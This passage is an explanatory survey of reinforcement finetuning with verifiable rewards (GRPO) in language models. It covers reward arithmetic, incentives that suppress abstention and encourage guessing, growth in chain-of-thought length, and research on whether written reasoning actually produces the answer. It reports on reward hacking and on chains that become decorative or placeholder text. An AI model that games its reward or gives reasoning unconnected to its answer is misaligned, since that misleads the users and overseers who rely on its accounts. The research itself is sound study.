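# Reinforcement finetuning and reasoning in language models: what the training signal rewards and what it neglects

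## How models are trained on answers that can be checked

Reinforcement finetuning with verifiable rewards, which most papers call "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and the training makes the correct ones more likely. Since 2024, developers have used this method to build reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They have used it most for mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers quickly and with little computation.

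### Base models, sampling and chains of thought

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until those predictions are good, and the result is called a base model. Researchers also use "base model" more loosely for any model that a reinforcement run starts from, even one that has already had other training.

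Software produces a response by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Because the draws are random, one question can yield eight different responses, and RLVR depends on that variety. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 1, a common choice during training, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

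A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The model predicts each token from the text before it, including its own reasoning, so later steps can use intermediate results. Even before reinforcement training, a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" could get a large model to reason this way. A rollout is one complete sampled response, including both the chain of thought and the final answer.

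### Imitation, preference and checking

The simplest kind of further training is supervised finetuning (SFT). Developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them token by token. There is no reward, and the model gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the example.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences instead of answers that can be checked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers collected people's comparisons between pairs of outputs and used them to finetune GPT-3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response people would prefer, and its score serves as the reward during training. This suits requests with no single right answer. Lambert's example in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* is explaining opportunity cost, where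 a person or a model has to judge whether the explanation is clear, complete and helpful.

RLVR keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. In Lambert's contrasting example, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The verifier extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the correct answer, 77.

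The swap has practical advantages. A program takes little compute to run and returns the same score every time. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, adds that flattery can raise a response's score from a learned scorer but not from a test suite, so long as passing the tests really is the goal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of the reasoning training because they are prone to reward hacking at scale, meaning that the trained model finds responses that score well without being good. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's gave noisier results than using the verifier alone.

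The price is coverage. Somebody must first find questions whose answers a program can check, and open-ended helpfulness mostly falls outside that set.

### What a verifier checks

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows the Tülu 3 team in sorting the checks into three types. The most common type compares the final answer with a known solution. The second, used for code, runs the program against unit tests, which are small tests with known inputs and outputs. The third checks whether the response meets a constraint on its form, such as a formatting instruction.

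The same number can be written in many ways, and a parser that misses an equivalent form when matching answers will mark a right answer wrong. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University dealt with this by rewriting their questions. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, they changed the question to ask for a + b + c, so that all 17,000 or so answers were whole numbers.

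Formal proof allows a much stricter check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a checker that tests whether code provably meets its written specification. A single training run called the checker an estimated 199,662 times.

The reward is usually binary: 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Some coding set-ups instead give partial credit for the share of tests passed. DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags, but neither of its two rewards depended on the content of the reasoning.

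### One training step

For the prime-number question, the software might sample a group of eight rollouts. Two reach the correct answer, 77. The other six make mistakes, such as leaving out 19 and getting 58, or counting 1 as a prime and getting 78. The verifier gives the two correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

The training algorithm now has to turn these rewards into instructions for changing the model. The most widely used algorithm in this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same question. The score is the rollout's advantage:

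advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities, to raise the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it for the rest. The size of the advantage determines how large the change is. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* that every token in a response receives the same advantage. In the example, all the text of a correct rollout gets +1.73, from its first word to the final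 77.

The software then samples answers to other questions from the slightly changed model. In the main run of *DeepSeek-R1*, each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per question for their 7-billion-parameter model, and smaller experiments often use eight.

Mroueh worked out what the formula does for any success rate. If a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight:

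| Correct rollouts | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question and strongly discourages a rare failure on an easy one. When there are only two possible rewards, their actual values make no difference, because the formula cancels their scale. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team gave wrong answers −1 instead of 0. With two correct answers out of eight, this makes the mean −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, but the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58.

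Mroueh also proved that repeating the procedure raises the success rate, at least in an idealized version where each update finds the best possible model. After each round, the odds of success equal the starting model's odds multiplied by a factor greater than one. With a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model (a coefficient of 1), a question answered correctly 25% of the time goes to about 77% after one round and settles near 81%. The proof does not cover questions that the starting model never gets right, because multiplying odds of zero by any factor gives zero.

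### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the numerator of the formula is zero. The denominator is zero too, so programmers add a small constant to it, and every advantage in the group is then zero. The reward therefore contributes nothing to the model's update, however good or bad the eight chains of thought were.

Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward are common in practice. If a model solves a question one time in twenty, all eight rollouts fail about 66% of the time, and the computation used on them yields no signal. For a question it solves half the time, the chance of a uniform group is under 1%. A model trained with GRPO therefore learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty, and fewer questions remain in that range as training succeeds. The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers saw the number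 of all-correct groups keep rising during their run.

To fix this, they discarded uniform groups and kept sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Plain GRPO reached 30%. A series of fixes raised that to 42%, and the last one, discarding uniform groups, raised it to 50%. Because each change was added to the previous ones, discarding uniform groups might not produce the same eight-point gain on its own.

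*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that discarding questions removes the hardest ones, from which a model has the most to learn. It proposes sampling more answers to these questions instead, so that a rare correct one can turn up.

### Keeping the updates small

GRPO modifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was the usual choice for RLHF. PPO also multiplies each change by an advantage, but it gets its baseline from a second trained network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for removing the critic. It is typically about as large as the model itself, and it has to estimate a value at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for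 Small Search Agents* (2026), this roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs.

GRPO kept PPO's other main device, clipping. The algorithm compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. Once the ratio moves outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the rewarded direction no longer improves the training objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping to prevent excessively large updates. The upper limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before reaching the limit, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team raised the upper limit to 1.28 to give unlikely tokens more room to rise.

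Another limit on training is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy. The Tülu 3 researchers found that weakening the penalty let their models drift further, and that more drift typically lowered the average score across all their tests. Later work has nonetheless weakened or dropped the penalty. DeepSeek set the coefficient at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and at 0.001 a year later in *DeepSeek-R1*, where it also replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team dropped the penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from where it began. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

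### How the method developed

Lambert remarks that rewarding a model for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Projects such as STaR and TRICE had used known answers to improve chains of thought in 2022 and 2023. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, but its rewards still came from a learned reward model. Training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH collection. Scores also rose on Chinese mathematics tests, which the researchers counted as out of domain because the reinforcement training had not included that kind of task.

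OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and reports that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It does not disclose the algorithm. The name RLVR came two months later with Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from a team that included Lambert. The team had first planned to call the method "RL with ground truth rewards", but changed the name because a unit test can accept many different correct programs. Tülu 3 used PPO, about 30,000 prompts and a reward of 10 for a correct response. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

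*DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, combined GRPO and verifiable rewards at a much larger scale. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised finetuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model. The model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This result compares one model before and after a single kind of training, so it is better evidence of how RLVR affects a score than a comparison of two separately built products. The chains of thought also grew much longer during the run. For the released R1 model, DeepSeek added supervised finetuning before and between the reinforcement learning stages and used reward models for general requests.

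By 2026 the method was routine. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls it a leading way to improve models on mathematics and code, though the paper is otherwise critical of how researchers measure its gains. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers chose RLVR over RLHF because all their training prompts allowed an unambiguous check, and that they ran a variant of GRPO after supervised finetuning. Researchers have applied the method to a search agent with only 0.8 billion parameters, and it has also been used at much larger scale. According to a lecture handout from Oakland University, DeepSeek-V3.2 used more than a tenth as much computation for reinforcement learning as for its original training, across more than 1,800 task environments.

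The method has spread to those environments, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as central to how the leading laboratories train their models. Epoch AI traces this spread back to o1's mathematics and coding problems. As the range of tasks has grown, the method has become harder to distinguish from RLHF. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, Lambert says the clean distinction is a teaching device that is rare in practice, since developers now combine verifiers with written grading criteria and other rewards. Controlled experiments on what RLVR does to a model still mostly use the plain version, on open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders can change one thing at a time in those models.

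The plain version rewards accuracy. Tu and colleagues argue that evaluators should also track abstention and calibration. Abstention is declining to give a definite answer because the question is unanswerable or the model does not know. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A binary reward accounts for neither abstention nor calibration, and because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, guessing can raise the reward but never lower it.

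## What a right-or-wrong reward pays for and what it ignores

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. Under a binary reward, a correct answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0, including "I don't know". Answering gets p on average, so it has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. This is true even of a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

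Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that on tests with binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer. The proof assumes that a right answer exists. At least one answer must then have some chance of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always earns 0. If a question has no acceptable answer, guessing and abstaining both earn 0.

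### The answer-or-abstain threshold

Taking points off for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c, then:

expected reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses c, and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 by answering. At 60% it loses an average of 0.6, so it does better to abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. A penalty of 0 gives the binary reward, with a threshold of zero.

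A developer who wants answers only above some confidence t can work backwards and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). (The preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace the rule to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to classify something. The threshold depends only on the differences between the rewards, so rewarding abstention works the same way as penalizing errors. Adding 3 to every reward in the example gives 4 for a correct answer, 3 for abstaining and 0 for an error, and the threshold stays at 75%.

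### Abstentions inside a GRPO group

Suppose that two of the eight rollouts for the prime-number question give 77, five give wrong totals and one is "I don't know". The advantages are still +1.73 for the two correct rollouts and −0.58 for the other six, so the update pushes down "I don't know" with the same weight as a wrong total. If no rollout is correct, every advantage is zero. A binary reward can therefore make an abstention less likely but never more likely.

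An abstention gets a negative advantage only if at least one of the other seven rollouts is correct, so the chance of this depends on how often the model gets the question right. If those seven are independent attempts and the model succeeds half the time, the chance is 99%. At a 5% success rate it is 30%, and on a question the model never gets right it is zero. The direct pressure against abstaining is weakest on the questions where abstaining would be most appropriate. If a model stops abstaining on those questions too, the change has to carry over from questions it sometimes answers correctly.

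Training on one kind of question can plausibly change a model's answers to another, because every question uses the same parameters. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect in a 3-billion-parameter model that had to judge whether a statement could be derived from given facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on derivable statements moved the model's verdict on underivable ones about as far as an update on underivable statements did (a ratio of 1.03). They did not measure the effect for "I don't know" answers, so their result suggests how training could reduce abstention, but not by how much.

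In groups that contain only abstentions and wrong answers, a penalty for errors gives the abstentions a positive advantage. But Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec* that GRPO's formula cancels the size of the penalty in these groups, because they have only two reward values. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, the abstentions get +1.73 and the errors −0.58 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9. The size affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that such groups are rare and become rarer during training.

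This can move the actual threshold far from the one the formula gives. When Yang and colleagues trained search agents with a penalty of 0.1, the formula put the threshold at about 9%, so the agents should have answered almost everything. Standard GRPO instead drove abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps. Both teams dealt with the problem by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With that change, a penalty of 3 in the example gives the abstentions +2.25 and the errors −0.75, while a penalty of 0.1 gives +0.075 and −0.025.

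### Different responses with the same reward

Abstention is only one of the things that a binary reward leaves out. These are some possible responses to the prime-number question:

| Response | Binary reward | Reward with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the primes correctly and answers 77 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts 9 as a prime, leaves out 2 and 7, and answers 77 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers 77 but adds that it may well be wrong | 1 | 1 |
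| Answers 58 with no sign of doubt | 0 | −3 |
| Answers 58 but adds that it may well be wrong | 0 | −3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The penalty only separates abstentions from errors. A chain of thought with two mistakes that cancel out still earns as much reward as a correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines separate scores for the reasoning and the answer in each response, and sets the reward equal to the answer score.

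Rewarding only right answers can still favor sound reasoning indirectly. Suppose half of a group's rollouts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half reason badly and reach it 30% of the time. The mean reward is 0.6, so sound reasoning scores 0.3 above it on average and bad reasoning 0.3 below. Training then favors sound reasoning overall, even though it also reinforces every lucky success. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers alone, then checked the reasoning in its solutions to the 2024 AIME. The model's pass@k was significantly lower when only correct answers with valid reasoning counted.

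The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is. A model that expresses doubt about every answer earns the same total as one that gives the same answers without any doubt, so training doesn't teach the model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy unless developers add a reward that scores this.

The reward also cannot indicate that a question is unanswerable. A verifier needs a known answer, so developers mostly train on questions that have one, and abstaining is never the correct response to those questions. Adding a question with missing information doesn't help unless the reward gives credit for pointing out the problem. Otherwise, all eight rollouts get 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

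### Why hallucinations arise and persist

In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues make a two-part argument about hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. The first part concerns the original training on text, before any reinforcement learning, and the second concerns the incentive to guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares generating statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting by counting as valid any statement to which it gives a probability above a certain cut-off. The paper considers this classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and proves that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate. The bound includes two corrections. One is small when there are far more wrong statements than right ones, and the other is small when the model is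 calibrated in a weak sense, which the paper argues is likely after ordinary pretraining. If a model cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones, it will therefore generate false ones.

Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a person to a birthday. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

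RLVR cannot have caused errors that the base model already made, and reasoning can remove some of them. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday the model never learned, and the only way to avoid an error on such questions is to abstain.

The second half of the argument explains why models still guess when unsure after further training. The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. If two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure will rank above the one that abstains.

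OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article published alongside the preprint, illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last two rows below follow from the article's figures:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct among questions answered | 24% | 46% |
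| Points per 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for errors in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a wrong answer loses 3 points. Some human exams have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. A model that is told the threshold can adjust to it, but no single model can be best at every threshold if the threshold is hidden. They also want the main benchmarks to make this change, since a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while hundreds of others reward guessing.

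*Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) cites the *Nature* paper's call to rescore the dominant benchmarks and describes similar efforts. One index deducts a point for each error, and only three of the 36 models tested on it scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones.

### From test scores to training rewards

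The survey of benchmarks covers how people grade finished models. This grading gives developers who want a high ranking a reason to prefer models that guess, but the survey does not establish what rewards they use in training. The preprint's abstract nonetheless attributes hallucinations to both training and evaluation. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote, goes further, saying that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as errors, though he calls the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI is more careful in its article, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

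Ravikumar separates the effect of a reward during training from the effect of choosing which models to release by their benchmark scores. A benchmark's scoring rule is part of training only when developers also train on that benchmark, as many do with GSM8K, so the claim about evaluation doesn't establish the claim about training. For plain RLVR, the claim about training doesn't need that support, because the reward itself is binary grading and the expected-reward argument applies to it directly. It is still unclear how far real training moves a model in the direction the reward favors.

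We cannot answer that from the SimpleQA comparison, because the two models are separate products and the article does not say how their training rewards differed. If anything, the comparison is evidence against a strong version of the evaluation claim, since OpenAI released the model that abstains more when most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues do not empirically separate the effect of incentives from that of missing knowledge. In his own study of open models, fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. He calls the role of the reward unproven, because models could produce the same result by following a request for sources. Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

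Bottman and Oblomkov tested how the penalty for wrong answers affects abstention. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and various penalties for errors, using the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The model was initially right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining would earn the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34. After 100 steps with penalties of about 0.6 and 1.9, it abstained on 1–3% of new problems, compared with 2% before training. With a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs. Because the runs differed mainly in the penalty, they are good evidence that the reward controls abstention, though only in one small model. They are little help in estimating how much abstention a binary reward removes, because the model hardly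 abstained to begin with. Evidence on that comes from other studies. In a before-and-after comparison, Yang and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-7B's abstention on questions with deleted evidence fall from 47% to 3–14%, and *KARL* (2026) reports that binary rewards suppressed abstention entirely.

However, the optimal policy is a poor guide to exactly what a model learns. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full credit for both correct answers and admissions of uncertainty. Abstaining on every question would be optimal under that rule, yet the trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a science test. Bottman and Oblomkov's model also departed from the optimal policy. With a penalty of about 2.9, which sets the threshold for answering at 75%, it kept answering 94% of problems because its accuracy rose past 75% during training.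 It abstained on only 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, although all of those had started below the threshold. At the highest penalty, it abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts.

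## What happens to the written reasoning

A binary reward depends only on the final answer, but the text before the answer changes a lot during training. Chains of thought usually get longer, and models more often check a result, abandon an approach or start again.

### Longer chains and the "aha moment"

The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose average response grew steadily during training to thousands of tokens. Three experts compiled a list of words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

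In one response midway through training, the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it stopped, wrote that this was "an aha moment", and went back over its steps. DeepSeek's researchers adopted the phrase and presented the episode as evidence that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies without being taught them.

The late surge in "wait" may simply have happened because the model had more room to start again. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

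R1-Zero's chains of thought were also hard to read, because they sometimes mixed English and Chinese and the reward did not discourage this. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the mixing gradually got worse without this reward and stayed stable with it, though the reward slightly lowered coding scores.

Other teams have seen the same growth in length. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used only 8,000 training problems and found that length and accuracy rose together in most of the open base models it tested. But length alone is a poor sign of better reasoning, because in some unstable runs models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

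### What base models already do

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, on 500 questions from the MATH dataset. They searched its responses for self-reflection using a list of phrases, with a second language model as a cross-check. The base model's responses already contained "Aha" and "wait", and one included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested also produced self-reflection. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and Llama models "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect this difference comes from the original training text.

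Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent in R1-Zero, although it did not create the behavior. The size of the increase is less clear. On the MATH questions, correct responses averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If responses grew that much, a five- to sevenfold rise in the count of reflective words need not mean that reflection made up a larger share of the text.

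Answers with reflection were also not reliably better. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Reflection may still be useful, since a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly. Reflection may also help during training by leading the model to try more approaches, which the comparison does not measure.

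### The length bias in GRPO

Part of the lengthening can come from the arithmetic of GRPO. In its original form, the algorithm averages over the tokens in each rollout, which in effect divides the rollout's advantage by its length. Take the group of eight from the prime-number example, with two correct rollouts at +1.73 and six wrong ones at −0.58, and suppose that some are 100 tokens long and others 1,000:

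| Rollout | Advantage | Length in tokens | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1.73 | 100 | +0.0173 |
| Correct, long | +1.73 | 1,000 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong, short | −0.58 | 100 | −0.0058 |
| Wrong, long | −0.58 | 1,000 | −0.00058 |

Each token of the short correct rollout is reinforced ten times as strongly as a token of the long correct one. Each token of the long wrong rollout is penalized only a tenth as strongly as a token of the short wrong one. Training therefore favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. As *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out, training on correct rollouts alone would tend to shorten responses, and training on wrong ones alone would tend to lengthen them.

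Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It divides every rollout by the same constant instead of by its own length, and it drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both versions. In both runs, length at first rose along with the reward. With plain GRPO, it kept rising after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and its wrong answers on the test questions were much shorter, while overall accuracy was similar. Responses still got longer without the bias, so the bias explains only some of the growth.

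It is uncertain whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, but the code used for training may have. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length either, yet Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they list.

### Models that start with useful habits gain more

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already does, a model without useful habits should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

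Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models of about 3 billion parameters, started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen's responses already showed four habits far more often than Llama's: checking intermediate results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target.

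That is only a correlation, so the researchers tested it by finetuning Llama, before the reinforcement learning, on Countdown solutions that another model had written to display particular habits. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones if they displayed the habits. Solutions with an empty chain, or with filler text of the same length, left Llama at about 30–35%. These controls rule out extra text and correct answers as the cause, so the results are strong evidence that the habits themselves caused the improvement, though only in one game and with small models.

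After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but reduced subgoals and backward reasoning. In Qwen, checking became less visible during training. Early on, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures.

### Whether the chain produces the answer

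A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model could produce an answer from the question alone and then write pages of plausible working without reducing its reward. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) devised two measures to study how training affects faithfulness.

For causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the chain off after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability of the answer that it originally gave. They repeat this for every possible cut and compare the results with the probability after the full chain:

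CIR = average over all k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a 90% probability from the first token to the last, CIR is 0 because the chain made no difference. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the chain and 90% for the second, the divergence is about 0.53 bits for each cut in the first half and 0 for the rest, so CIR is about 0.27.

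Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures what a reader could learn from the chain. The researchers delete every occurrence of the answer from the chain and ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. A chain can pass with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Neither measure checks whether the steps are correct, unlike CoT-Pass@K, which counts a right answer only if its reasoning is valid.

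Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises that programs can grade. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the chain short barely changed the answer. Accuracy could still improve, as it did on a matrix transformation task where the model's chains shrank to vague plans without any intermediate matrices. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end, its chain consisted of the words "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt's formatting instructions.

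They also trained models to answer directly, with no chain. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the direct models did about as well, averaging 5 percentage points higher. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because it shows, without relying on the measures alone, that the low-scoring chains contributed little to accuracy.

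Harder mathematics gave the opposite result. On the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues think that training improves the chain when a task can't be learned without intermediate steps, and that the chain gets worse when a shortcut is enough. The ReasoningGym results broadly fit this. SR fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 points, although changes in CIR did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy.

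Results also varied with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter version ended with a high SR on more of them. In the smaller model, longer chains tended to score higher on both measures, so the extra length is not always padding.

### Two remedies

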